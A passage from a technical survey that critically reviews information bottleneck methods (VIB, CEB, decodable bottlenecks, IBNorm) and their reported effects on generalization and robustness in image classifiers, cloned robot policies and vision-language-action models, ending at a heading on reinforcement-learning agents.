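Nobody can compute I(X;Z) or I(Z;Y) exactly for a large image classifier. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each with a bound that can be estimated from training examples. In this method, called the variational information bottleneck (VIB), a stochastic encoder maps each input x to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of Z. Training draws Z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The decoder gives each label a probability q(y|z). A prior r(z), which is standard normal in every coordinate, replaces the unknown overall distribution of Z.

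The first bound concerns the useful information. I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) plus the average of log p(y|z), where p(y|z) is the true probability of the label given Z. No other distribution predicts the labels better on average, so putting the decoder in its place can only lower the result:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

H(Y) does not depend on the network, so raising this bound means lowering −log q(y|z), the usual classification loss.

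For the other term, I(X;Z) is the average of log( p(z|x) / p(z) ), where p(z) is the distribution of Z over all inputs. Replacing p(z) with the prior adds KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)], which is never negative, so

I(X;Z) ≤ average of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

Together the two bounds give the loss for one training example:

−log q(y|z) + β · KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

Here β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β means more compression, the reverse of the 1999 convention. For a single coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 5.5 bits when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. If every input had those same values of 2 and 0.1, Z would carry no information about the input but the penalty would still be 5.5 bits, so the penalty can fall without any real compression.

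### The first results

On MNIST, a deterministic network misclassified 1.38% of the 10,000 test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered this to 1.34%, and VIB lowered it to 1.13%, or 21 fewer images than dropout. Another group had reached 1.17% with a penalty on overconfident predictions.

Alemi and colleagues also plotted training and test error against β. When β was very small, the test error was higher than the training error, a sign of overfitting. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rate jumped, because Z then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when Z held roughly 10 to 100 bits.

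Alemi and colleagues trained new layers on the output of a frozen pretrained network to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. VIB reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.75% for a deterministic version. The pretrained network did slightly better than both, at 80.4%, which the researchers attributed to short training or poorly chosen settings.

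"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" also tested adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. One attack altered 30 images to try to make the ImageNet networks classify them as soccer balls. It always succeeded against the deterministic networks, but against the VIB network it succeeded only 17 times and had to change the images much more. The VIB network also misclassified the other 13 altered images, but not as soccer balls.

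### A separate prior for each class

VIB penalises useful bits along with superfluous ones. With ten equally common classes, its penalty cannot fall below 3.3 bits unless the representation loses information about the label. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only the superfluous bits, I(X;Z|Y).

Z depends on the input alone, so I(X;Z|Y) is the average of log( p(z|x) / p(z|y) ), where p(z|y) is the distribution of Z within a class. Fischer replaces p(z|y) with a learned prior for each label, b(z|y). As before, the replacement can only raise the average:

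I(X;Z|Y) ≤ average of log( p(z|x) / b(z|y) )

The loss for one example, in the form that Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, use, is

−log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · log( p(z|x) / b(z|y) )

A lower ρ means more compression, and each increase of 1 divides the penalty's weight by 2.7. If all images of a class have the same distribution of Z and the prior matches it, the penalty is zero.

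In Fischer and Alemi's simple version, the encoder computes a vector f(x) and adds noise with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate, and the prior for class y is a Gaussian around a learned centre m. The penalty is then, on average, ½‖f(x) − m‖², half the squared distance from the image's representation to the centre of its class. In this form, CEB clusters each class's representations under noise. Sefidgaran and colleagues use Gaussian-mixture priors, which allow a class several centres.

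### Clean, corrupted and adversarial images

Fischer trained 60 networks on FashionMNIST with the same architecture and settings: four deterministic ones, and four at each of seven values of ρ for both VIB and CEB. Both penalties improved test accuracy, and CEB beat VIB at every ρ. Resistance to attack rose steadily as ρ fell. At ρ = 0, the estimated I(X;Z) settled at 3.3 bits, exactly enough to distinguish ten classes. Lowering ρ to −1 reduced accuracy a lot and made the networks only slightly more robust.

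More compression also made one safety check less reliable for VIB. Fischer tried to detect images of random noise by measuring how much information the encoder kept about them. With a threshold that accepted 95% of real clothing images, the VIB network at ρ = 4 accepted none of the noise images, while the more compressed one at ρ = 0 accepted 81%. CEB at ρ = 0 accepted none.

Another experiment replaced the training labels with random ones. The deterministic networks always began to memorise them after about 40 epochs, but networks trained with either penalty and ρ below 6 learned nothing in 100 epochs. The objective does not rule out memorising, because an encoder that outputs memorised labels has a very low loss on the training set. The penalty probably kept training from finding such an encoder, an effect that the bounds do not describe.

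On CIFAR-10, Fischer trained three large networks at ρ = 0 and three at ρ = 5, and reported the best network from each group. The more compressed network scored 97.5% on the usual test images, compared with 97.1% for the other. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind, the more compressed network scored 93.6% and the other 91.9%.

Fischer and Alemi then trained 25 smaller CIFAR-10 networks with ρ from −1 to 5. The eight with ρ below 1 performed at chance. Among the others, compression made little difference to accuracy on unaltered test images, which ranged from 93.9% to 95.1%, compared with 94.4% for the deterministic network. Under one attack, however, CEB networks kept more than 80% accuracy, while the deterministic network kept 66%. All these networks lacked batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations. With that layer, the deterministic network reached 97.3%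 on unaltered images, but CEB networks rarely exceeded 10% under a different attack that limits the change to each pixel. Much of the robustness therefore depended on leaving out a layer that improves accuracy.

Their ImageNet study compared 80 CEB networks with six deterministic ones. At the ρ that gave the best clean accuracy, CEB raised that accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the architecture, and reduced errors on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Under a strong targeted attack, CEB raised the accuracy of a 152-layer network from 0.09% to 17.09%.

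A network can appear robust because it hides the gradients that attacks use. To check for this, Fischer tested the CEB network on adversarial images made with other networks. These images fooled it even less often than images made for it directly. This is evidence against hidden gradients, though images made with another network are often weaker attacks.

None of these CEB comparisons reported the generalization gap. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images, or under distribution shift and adversarial attack, where the classical bounds do not apply.

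### Information that the decoder can use

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, count only information that a chosen family of decoders can extract. If V is the family, for example all networks of a certain size, the decodable information about the label is

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − lowest average of −log f(y|z) over decoders f in V

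This equals I(Z;Y) when the decoder is unrestricted. If the encoder numbers the robot's sixteen scenes at random, I(Z;Y) is still 1 bit, but a decoder that applies a single cutoff can generally extract only part of it.

For the compression term, they take the images of one class, give each an arbitrary label, and ask how well a decoder in V could learn those labels from Z. A decoder that can do this can tell images of the same class apart, so it can memorise. Writing D for the decodable information about such labels, averaged over classes and labellings, the decodable information bottleneck minimises

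−I_V(Z→Y) + β · D

In practice, three or four extra decoders try to learn fixed arbitrary labels within each class while the encoder trains to make them fail.

Dubois and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ideal case, in which the input determines the label, Z has as much decodable information about the label as possible, and D is zero. Every decoder in V that fits the training set as well as possible then also has the lowest achievable loss on new data, because no decoder in V can treat a training image differently from a new image of the same class. The guarantee requires D to be zero on the true distribution, but during training D can only be estimated from the training set. Dubois and colleagues leave open whether a small nonzero D also gives a bound.

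In their main experiment, they trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with different values of β to vary the compression. For each encoder, they then looked for a decoder that fitted the training images but did as badly as possible on the test images. As β rose, D fell and the gap between training and test performance shrank steadily. Test performance improved until β reached about 10, then got worse as the encoder lost information about the labels, even though the gap kept shrinking.

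Another test used CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with handwritten digits. As β rose, a decoder read the digits from Z less accurately, although the encoder was not explicitly trained to discard them.

They also measured D in 562 convolutional networks that had all reached the same low training loss. D's rank correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best of four older measures in the same networks. For the gap in log loss, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.36.

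### Noise and ordinary regularization

A rival explanation is that these methods work because they add noise, smooth the decision boundary or simply act as another form of regularization, the general name for techniques that discourage overfitting. Dubois and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched comparison. They trained the encoder in several ways and measured the log loss of decoders on test images, where lower is better:

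| Training of the encoder | Average loss | Loss with the worst decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Noise only | 4.34 | 8.61 |
| Weight decay | 4.96 | 10.25 |
| VIB | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Dropout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Decodable bottleneck | 1.38 | 1.41 |

Noise without a penalty gave only about 9% of the decodable bottleneck's average improvement, so adding a stochastic layer does not explain the result. But dropout gave 97% of the improvement. The decodable bottleneck was clearly better than dropout only with the worst decoder, and it was slightly worse in a standard classification setting. Dropout may itself compress the representation, but the table does not show whether it does.

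Log loss also exaggerates the differences. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of 2.3. The unregularized networks did worse, which can happen only if they were very confident in wrong answers, so part of the improvement may come from lower confidence rather than fewer errors.

In the ImageNet experiment of Alemi and colleagues, the network with a stochastic layer but no penalty scored 78.87%, close to the deterministic network and 1.25 points below VIB. This shows that the penalty matters, but not whether the gain comes from compression or from noise, because the layer without a penalty may have had little noise. On MNIST, they observed that training without a penalty shrinks the spread σ towards zero, so the layer becomes almost deterministic.

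CEB with a fixed amount of noise avoids part of this problem. Fischer and Alemi tested two such networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The error score was 52.0 at ρ = 0 and 61.2 at ρ = 5, where the penalty's weight is less than 1% of its value at ρ = 0. But a weakly penalised network can still enlarge f(x) until noise of spread 1 hardly matters. With Gaussian noise, I(X;Z) depends on how widely the representations spread relative to the noise, so compression and effective noise are almost the same thing. A sharper control would hold the ratio of representation spread to noise fixed without the penalty, for example by rescaling the layer before adding noise.

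The strength of the penalty sometimes made little difference to accuracy on clean images. Five CEB networks with the same 152-layer ImageNet architecture had accuracies within 0.1 points of each other, although the strongest penalty had about 150 times the weight of the weakest.

The amount of compression does not explain CEB's lead over VIB either. On FashionMNIST, the two methods had nearly the same estimated I(X;Z) at every ρ, but CEB was more accurate and more robust. With perfect priors and matching weights, the two methods would have the same objective. Fischer attributes the lead to CEB's tighter bound. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that, in an earlier version of Fischer's work, the advantage may have come from more flexible approximations than VIB's single fixed Gaussian. The 2020 FashionMNIST experiment partly addresses this because VIB had a learned mixture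 of 240 Gaussians.

One explanation for the robustness of VIB networks on MNIST does not involve compression. These networks resisted one attack surprisingly well even when β was almost zero, whereas the deterministic and dropout networks had an accuracy of 0%. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the noisy layer and decoder together acting as an approximately quadratic classifier, which earlier work had proved can be more robust than a linear one. Robustness to a simpler attack did increase with β, so the shape of the classifier is unlikely to be the full explanation.

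### Compression in normalization layers

*IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating information. It modifies LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each example's activations to mean 0 and variance 1. IBNorm first moves each activation towards the mean, then rescales as usual. A distance r from the mean becomes r/λ in version S, ln(1 + r/λ) in version L and tanh(r/λ) in version T.

They report test accuracy and benchmark scores, but not the generalization gap. On ImageNet, version L raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 71.5% to 76.8%. A 50-layer convolutional network reached 76.2% with batch normalization and 79.2% with version L. Version T raised the average score of a language model with about a billion parameters from 0.205 to 0.216 on one group of benchmarks.

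Version S casts doubt on the explanation. It divides every distance by λ, but then rescales to variance 1, which undoes the division. The layer therefore computes the same thing as LayerNorm, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Version S still reached 75.8% with the vision transformer, a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5.3 for version L. Most of version L's gain therefore seems to come from something other than compression, such as differences in training or chance.

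Changing λ should not affect version S either, but in a language model with 60 million parameters, values of 0.5, 4 and 8 gave average scores between 0.290 and 0.295 on another group of benchmarks. LayerNorm scored 0.291. Changing λ does affect version L, and too much compression hurt its performance. On the first group of benchmarks, its score fell from 0.206 at λ = 4 to 0.188 at λ = 8, below LayerNorm's 0.192.

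Zou and colleagues also state a theorem that their layers always score strictly better on the bottleneck objective than standard normalization. The theorem cannot be right as stated, because its condition allows a layer that leaves every distance unchanged, and such a layer is just LayerNorm.

### Penalties on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, then predicts the class from them. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on the mutual information between the input and these concepts. It reports test accuracy for six types of model, but again not the generalization gap.

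The penalty helped more on some datasets than on others. In one common type of model, it raised accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7% on bird photographs and from 79.7% to between 85% and 86% on a set of everyday objects and animals. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the changes were small and some were negative, with one model's accuracy falling from 83.6% to 82.3%.

Two results make it doubtful that compression caused the gain. First, raising the penalty's weight β from 0.1 to 0.9 changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on each dataset, which suggests that something common to all the settings produced much of the gain. The penalised models also contain added noise, which the unpenalised models generally lack. Second, the researchers estimated that some unpenalised models compressed the input more than the penalised ones. They interpret this as harmful over-compression, in which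 the unpenalised models discard useful features too.

The paper's theorem does not cover these experiments. It guarantees a tighter generalization bound only if β is below a threshold that shrinks as the training set grows. With 1,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the threshold is at most 0.004, but the main experiments used β = 0.5.

### Bottleneck width and unfamiliar dynamics

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) changes the width of a layer instead of adding a penalty. The network predicts the next step of a time series rather than a class. Each series comes from a system with three variables, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. A random rotation spreads the three variables over ten noisy inputs, which pass through a fixed recurrent network, a trained bottleneck layer and a linear readout.

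Rajpal and Goodman measured prediction loss on new rotations of the training systems and on systems absent from training. The network did well on both with the bottleneck layer, but without it the network fitted its training data and failed on both tests, leaving a large generalization gap. They conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalization. However, the network without it also appears to have no trained layer before the readout, so the comparison may show the benefit of learning a representation rather than of making it narrow.

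The results of varying the layer's width support that reading. The loss under both kinds of shift fell as the layer widened to ten units, the same as the number of inputs, and rose only slightly beyond that. A three-unit layer can represent the three underlying variables, but it did worse than a ten-unit one. Activity in the wide layer still occupied about three dimensions, so training produced a compact representation without a narrow layer to force it.

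## Experiments that compress cloned policies

Researchers can add an information penalty to behaviour cloning just as they can to a classifier. The results are harder to interpret because most studies report how often a robot completes its task rather than how well its actions match the expert's on new data.

### A penalty on the combined features

In *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues divide a policy into three parts. Feature extractors process the camera images, the robot's readings of its own position and, in some tasks, a written instruction. A fusion network combines the extracted features, X, into a representation, Z, and a final network turns Z into an action. Training minimises the squared error of the action plus β · I(X;Z), so a larger β compresses Z more.

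Here X stands for the extracted features, not the raw input. If the extractors are deterministic, Z carries the same amount of information about both, because it depends on the raw input only through the features. In many of the experiments the image extractor stayed frozen, but the fusion network still trained on the demonstrations, so the encoder as a whole was learned.

To estimate I(X;Z), they used MINE (mutual information neural estimation), which trains a second network, the critic, to tell true pairs of x and z from pairs shuffled at random. If T(x,z) is the critic's score, then in natural units

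I(X;Z) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln( average of e^T over shuffled pairs )

Training adjusts the critic to raise the right-hand side and the policy to lower it. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the information, whereas the variational bottleneck penalises an upper bound. Reducing an upper bound to 10 bits guarantees that Z holds at most 10 bits about X, but reducing a lower bound to 10 bits does not, because Z may still determine X in a way that the critic fails to detect. If the fusion network adds no noise, the true I(X;Z) is often infinite or constant anyway. In practice, the penalty makes it hard for a small critic to match each z with its x.

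Bai and colleagues tested six image encoders on CortexBench, a set of 14 simulated control tasks, and four policies on LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. Each setting had three random seeds. The penalty raised the average success rate for all ten. On CortexBench, the average rose from 73.4% to 78.1% for ResNet, which they trained from scratch, and from 57.0% to 59.3% for VC-1, a frozen pretrained encoder. On LIBERO, it rose from 48.2% to 53.8% for BC-VILT, a transformer policy. The table gives success rates with their standard deviations over the seeds:

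| Policy | Tasks | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Adroit (a robot hand) | 66.0 ± 5.3 | 72.0 ± 2.0 |
| ResNet | Meta-World (tabletop tasks) | 81.1 ± 1.2 | 83.2 ± 0.8 |
| ResNet | DMControl (walking, reaching) | 74.9 ± 6.2 | 84.9 ± 3.5 |
| ResNet | TriFinger (a three-fingered robot) | 71.6 ± 0.9 | 72.3 ± 1.8 |
| BC-VILT | LIBERO-Goal | 76.2 ± 3.0 | 83.8 ± 3.4 |
| BC-VILT | LIBERO-Object | 43.0 ± 3.9 | 52.0 ± 3.0 |
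| BC-VILT | LIBERO-Spatial | 67.2 ± 2.3 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| BC-VILT | LIBERO-Long | 6.5 ± 0.9 | 8.7 ± 1.5 |

Many of the gains are small compared with the standard deviations. VC-1, for example, gained 1.3 points on the robot hand, where the standard deviations were 7 and 9 points. On individual CortexBench tasks, 56 of 84 results rose, 9 stayed the same and 19 fell. Still, all 40 averages of a policy's results over a group of tasks rose, which would be very unlikely if the penalty had no effect and the comparison were fair.

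The comparison was not quite even, because the penalised version of each policy had its β tuned, sometimes separately for each task. On CortexBench, Bai and colleagues also tested each policy every 5 or 10 epochs and reported the checkpoint with the highest success rate, which inflates the results of both versions. If a policy's true success rate is 50% and each test has 25 trials, the best of ten tests averages about 65%. On LIBERO they avoided this inflation by using the final checkpoint, but β still varied between policies and groups of tasks.

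In the LIBERO experiments, β ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, and BC-VILT improved only within a narrow part of that range. The best value depended on the tasks, but values near 0.0001 gave the most dependable gains.

Gains were small for the three-fingered robot, under 2 points for every encoder. Bai and colleagues attribute this to plain images that contain little information to discard. They also found the penalty less effective on LIBERO-Spatial, where the instruction identifies a bowl by its position, and suggest that too much compression damages information about layout. The results for the two transformer policies, which gained 3.5 and 4.5 points there, are consistent with this explanation. But a simpler policy, BC-MLP, gained 11.7 points on the same tasks, slightly more than on LIBERO-Goal.

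Without the penalty, BC-VILT succeeded on LIBERO-Object 56.2% of the time after training on 10 demonstrations per task, but only 43.0% after training on 45. Bai and colleagues suspect that the quality of the demonstrations caused the drop. The penalty raised the success rate with 45 demonstrations to 52.0%, but this gain looks less impressive because the ordinary policy did better with only 10.

In trials on a real robot arm, the penalty also helped VC-1 pick up objects and place them in a bowl. It helped CogAct, a large vision-language-action model (a network that maps images and a written instruction to actions), on most tasks, including unfamiliar combinations of object and bowl. Each task had only 10 trials, so one extra success raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

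### From success rates to generalization

None of these results measures the generalization gap. A policy may succeed more often because its gap is smaller, because it fits the demonstrations better, or because its remaining errors matter less. Finding out which would require comparing the action error on the training demonstrations with the error on held-out demonstrations from the same source. Bai and colleagues set aside 5 of the 50 demonstrations for each LIBERO task, which would have allowed this comparison, but they report only success rates.

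The LIBERO results are also weak evidence of how the policies would perform in unfamiliar conditions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, point out that LIBERO's test scenes follow the same distribution as its demonstrations. Bai and colleagues themselves list robustness to changed environments as an open question.

On LIBERO-Goal, the estimate of I(X;Z) fell to a quarter of its original value as success rose by 7.7 points. The penalty lowered the estimate it targets, but other regularization might have raised success as much. The paper has no matched comparison with dropout or added noise. In the classifiers of Dubois and colleagues, dropout did nearly as well as the best bottleneck.

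The theoretical support is weak too. Bai and colleagues cite as a theorem the bound that Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby conjectured, which fails for the encoder that memorises random labels. Their version of the formula appears to contain 2I in place of 2^I, but the bound fails either way, because the two are equal at 1 bit, the most that encoder's output can carry. They also cite Theorem 2 of Kawaguchi and colleagues, which includes the encoder information, I(φ;S). The penalty Bai and colleagues use does not target that term, and they did not measure it.

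### Penalties in larger models

Bai and colleagues left large vision-language-action models mostly untested. *IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a variational bottleneck to a policy built on a video generator with 5 billion parameters. A new module condenses the generator's features into 36 tokens of 32 numbers each and applies the usual noise and penalty to these tokens during training. The team trained the policy on LIBERO and tested it on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which changes the camera angle, lighting, background and other conditions.

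Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty and the module separately. These are the success rates for all seven kinds of change and for four of them:

| Change | Neither | Penalty only | Module only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven kinds | 73.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 79.1% |
| Camera angle | 49.8% | 56.0% | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 83.1% | 85.2% | 93.4% |
| Sensor noise | 61.3% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 78.3% |
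| Background | 63.3% | 65.5% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

The penalty did not improve the original features as a whole, but it added 4.8 points once the module was in place. This comparison is fairly clean because the two versions share an architecture, though the paper does not report the spread over training runs. Intermediate penalties and module sizes worked best.

The penalty's largest gain, 14.1 points, was on noisy camera images, while on new backgrounds it added only half a point. This does not fit the usual explanation very well, because if the penalty helped by removing background detail, one would expect the largest gain on new backgrounds. Training with noise in the tokens may make a policy more tolerant of noise in general, and without a penalty the module can shrink that noise to almost nothing.

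Training on more varied data can produce a similar score. *LIBERO-Plus* reports 79.6% for a different model fine-tuned on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied versions of the LIBERO scenes. The compressed policy in *IronMan* still did much worse under larger changes. On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, it succeeded 79.4% of the time in the tidy scenes it had trained on and 12.1% of the time in randomised ones.

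Chen and colleagues found that a similar penalty did harm. Their policy has only 49 million parameters, and a selection module reduces the 256 visual tokens from each camera to 48. They tested every combination of this module and a variational penalty on LIBERO:

| Visual tokens per camera | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| 48 selected | 97.0% | 75.9% |

Reducing the number of tokens helped a great deal, but this is not clear evidence for compression in bits. Each of the 48 tokens consists of 768 numbers, which can still hold a lot of superfluous detail. The module also bases its selection on the instruction. When Chen and colleagues kept the image and swapped the instruction, the visual tokens changed by 49.7% with the module and by 5.4% without it. Most of the gain came on LIBERO-Goal, where success rose from 55.8% to 95.8%. The scene in LIBERO-Goal is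 always the same, and only the instruction identifies the task.

Adding the penalty to the selected tokens reduced the effect of swapping instructions to 13.6% and success on LIBERO-Goal to 33.0%. The penalty pulls every token towards the same distribution, regardless of which details the instruction makes important. But Chen and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, with one random seed, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage.

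The training curves are also puzzling. A bottleneck often raises the training loss, but the penalised policies ended with a lower training loss than the unpenalised policy, which succeeded most often. The policies' generalization gaps are unknown because Chen and colleagues held out no demonstrations for validation.

They also tested a frozen visual encoder, which lowered average success from 97.0% to 77.2% and raised the training loss. Wang's advice to freeze encoders assumes a comparable training loss, so this result does not contradict it, but does show that the assumption can fail.

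### Removing features after training

A penalty changes training throughout, so it is hard to tell whether the final policy does better because it holds less information. In *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also removed features from already trained diffusion policies, which start from random actions and refine them in steps. Blanking out an entire block of inner features raised the success rate in three of four simulated tasks and lowered it in the fourth. Each setting had 10,000 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The features in that block evidently did more harm than good in some tasks, although blanking them out removes a computation as well as information.

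They then trained policies with a variational penalty on the same network block. On RoboTwin, success rates rose on most tasks, for instance from 70% to 91% for passing a block between hands and from 61% to 88% for opening a microwave, but fell from 49% to 42% for placing one object to the right of another. In this type of network, other connections carry features around the penalised block, so the penalty does not limit the total information that reaches the action.

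Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, asked whether an action network does better with features from one layer of a frozen vision-language network or from several. They justify their approach with a bottleneck objective that penalises superfluous information. With three seeds per setting, 47 of 54 ways of combining layers did worse than the best single layer. Of the 18 combinations that included that layer, 17 did worse than using it alone.

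The extra layers could not have supplied new, harmful information about the input, because a deeper layer cannot add any. Including one changes only the form of that information. The comparison also favours single layers, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 28 to 36 layers after seeing the results.

### When the instruction looks superfluous

Which information is superfluous depends on the training data. If every training scene allows only one task, the image already determines the action and the instruction adds nothing. Chen and colleagues found this on RoboTwin, where removing the instruction raised success by 2.7 points. On LIBERO-Goal, however, removing it cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%.

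An ideal bottleneck trained on data like RoboTwin's could therefore drop the instruction without worsening its objective. The robot would do well on scenes from the same distribution but ignore any new request in a familiar scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ordinary vision-language-action models and addresses it by training the policy to increase the mutual information between the instruction and the action, given the image. This improved results by 11.3% on a benchmark whose conditions differ from the training data.

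### Hiding the task from the demonstrator

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues restricted what the demonstrator could see rather than the learner's representation. For example, a person steers through a maze with most of the map hidden. The recordings still contain the whole map, and the policy trains on them by ordinary behaviour cloning.

Their theorem concerns tasks drawn at random from a population. Let T be the task and Z the demonstrator's internal state when choosing an action, so that I(T;Z) measures how much the demonstrator's choices can depend on the particular task. The learner gets n demonstrations of each of m tasks. There are |A| possible actions and M possible policies, a run has H steps, and R is the largest total reward. For a deterministic demonstrator, leaving out constants and smaller terms, they state that with probability at least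 1 − 2δ

average lost reward ≲ R · H · ( e₁ + e₂ + √( I(T;Z) · |A| · ln(|A|/δ) / m ) + ln(Mm/δ) / n )

Here e₁ is how often the demonstrator's action differs from the best one, and e₂ is how often the trained policy disagrees with its own training demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same tasks reduce only the last term. The term with the square root shrinks with more tasks or with a less informed demonstrator, and halving I(T;Z) has the same effect on it as doubling m. However, a blindfolded demonstrator may choose worse actions, which would raise e₁. Zisselman and colleagues argue that e₁ can stay at zero if the reward depends only on finishing the task, however long it takes.

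The proof applies Theorem 1 of Kawaguchi and colleagues, with the task as the input, the demonstrator's internal state as the representation and the action as the label. That theorem requires a fixed encoder, and the demonstrator resembles one because training the policy does not change how the person perceives a task or decides what to do. The bound therefore has no I(φ;S) term.

However, Theorem 1 also requires the decoder to receive only Z, but the cloned policy receives the full recording. Suppose the demonstrator sees nothing and always moves right, so I(T;Z) is zero. A policy could memorise what the training mazes look like, move right in those and move left in all others. It would match every demonstration but be wrong in nearly every new maze, as long as unseen mazes far outnumber the training mazes. Yet with enough training mazes and demonstrations of each, the bound would approach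 zero. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every policy that fits the demonstrations. A real network would probably learn the simpler rule of always moving right, but the theorem does not account for that preference.

The bound would be loose even without this problem. With 1 bit of task information, four actions, 200 tasks and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.30. Multiplying it by R and H gives a bound that exceeds the largest possible reward for any run longer than three steps.

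### Mazes and pegs

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. Zisselman and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to play two video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in the other, the player must also collect keys to open locks. Each volunteer played 200 training levels of each game twice, once seeing the full view and once seeing only the area around the player.

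Policies trained on either kind of demonstration did about equally well on the training levels. As training continued, the policy that copied blindfolded players kept improving on new levels, while the other got slightly worse. Unlike success rates on LIBERO, this comparison measures a gap between training and new tasks.

Blindfolded players took longer routes, averaging 52 steps in the maze instead of 29, so their recordings contained more data. To check whether this explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues trained another policy on more than twice as many ordinary demonstrations of the same levels. These are the scores on new mazes, averaged over ten seeds, for policies trained on 100 levels:

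| Demonstrations | Number | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 ± 0.29 |
| Full view, extra data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 ± 0.30 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 ± 0.47 |

The extra data closed only a tenth of the difference, so the number of steps does not explain it.

They also taught a real robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shape. The operator steered the arm using images from cameras on its wrist, and the blindfold was software that masked the hole in those images. In a further test, they replaced the mask with random noise of varying strength. The policies trained on square and star pegs, then faced a plus and an ellipse they had never seen:

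| Operator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square, star | Plus, ellipse | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% | 50.5 points |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% | 6.5 points |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% | 21.5 points |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% | 4.5 points |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% | −2 points |

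Moderate noise and masking greatly improved performance on the new shapes, but heavy noise undid much of the gain. The gap in performance between old and new shapes was smaller for the heavy-noise policy than for the moderate-noise policy, but only because the heavy-noise policy did badly on both.

The theorem does not cover this experiment because it assumes a finite set of actions, whereas the arm moves continuously. Two training shapes are also far too few for a useful bound.

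### Less information or more searching

A blindfold reduces the demonstrator's information and also changes their behaviour. People who cannot see the hole turn the peg back and forth until it fits, and a policy that copies this search can use it on an unfamiliar shape. The search also takes the arm through more positions, so the policy learns what to do after a small error. That would explain why success rose even on the square and star pegs, where there was no new task to generalize to. Zisselman and colleagues give a similar explanation.

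The policy learns only from the recorded observations and actions. If a demonstrator who could see the shape acted out the same search, the recordings would be identical, and so would the trained policy. Not knowing the shape can therefore help only by changing the demonstrator's actions.

The amount of searching does not fully account for the results either. Zisselman and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each set of demonstrations spread over the arm's possible angles. Entropy rose steadily with the noise, from 3.17 with a clear view to 3.46 with heavy noise, but success on new shapes peaked at moderate noise. Moderate noise raised the entropy only to 3.26, yet success on the plus went from 20% to 96%. The measure covers only the arm's angle, so it could miss other changes in how people moved. Heavy noise also made 42% of the demonstrations fail, which would hurt a policy however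 widely people searched.

Blindfolded demonstrations add new situations as well as new actions in the same situation, so they do not clearly support Wang's advice to collect more varied actions. Researchers could separate these effects by asking fully informed operators to search on purpose, or by cutting the searching out of the blindfolded recordings and training on what remains. Zisselman and colleagues did neither, and they did not estimate I(T;Z) for any of their demonstrators.

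## Experiments that compress reinforcement-learning agents

An agent that learns from reward collects its own training data by acting, so a bottleneck changes what the agent explores and learns from, as well as its final policy. For example, if noise in Z makes a game character fall into a pit early in every run, the agent never sees the rest of the level. Because compressed and uncompressed agents train on different data, it is harder to attribute a gain to compression than it is with classifiers or cloned policies.

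### Switching the noise off while acting

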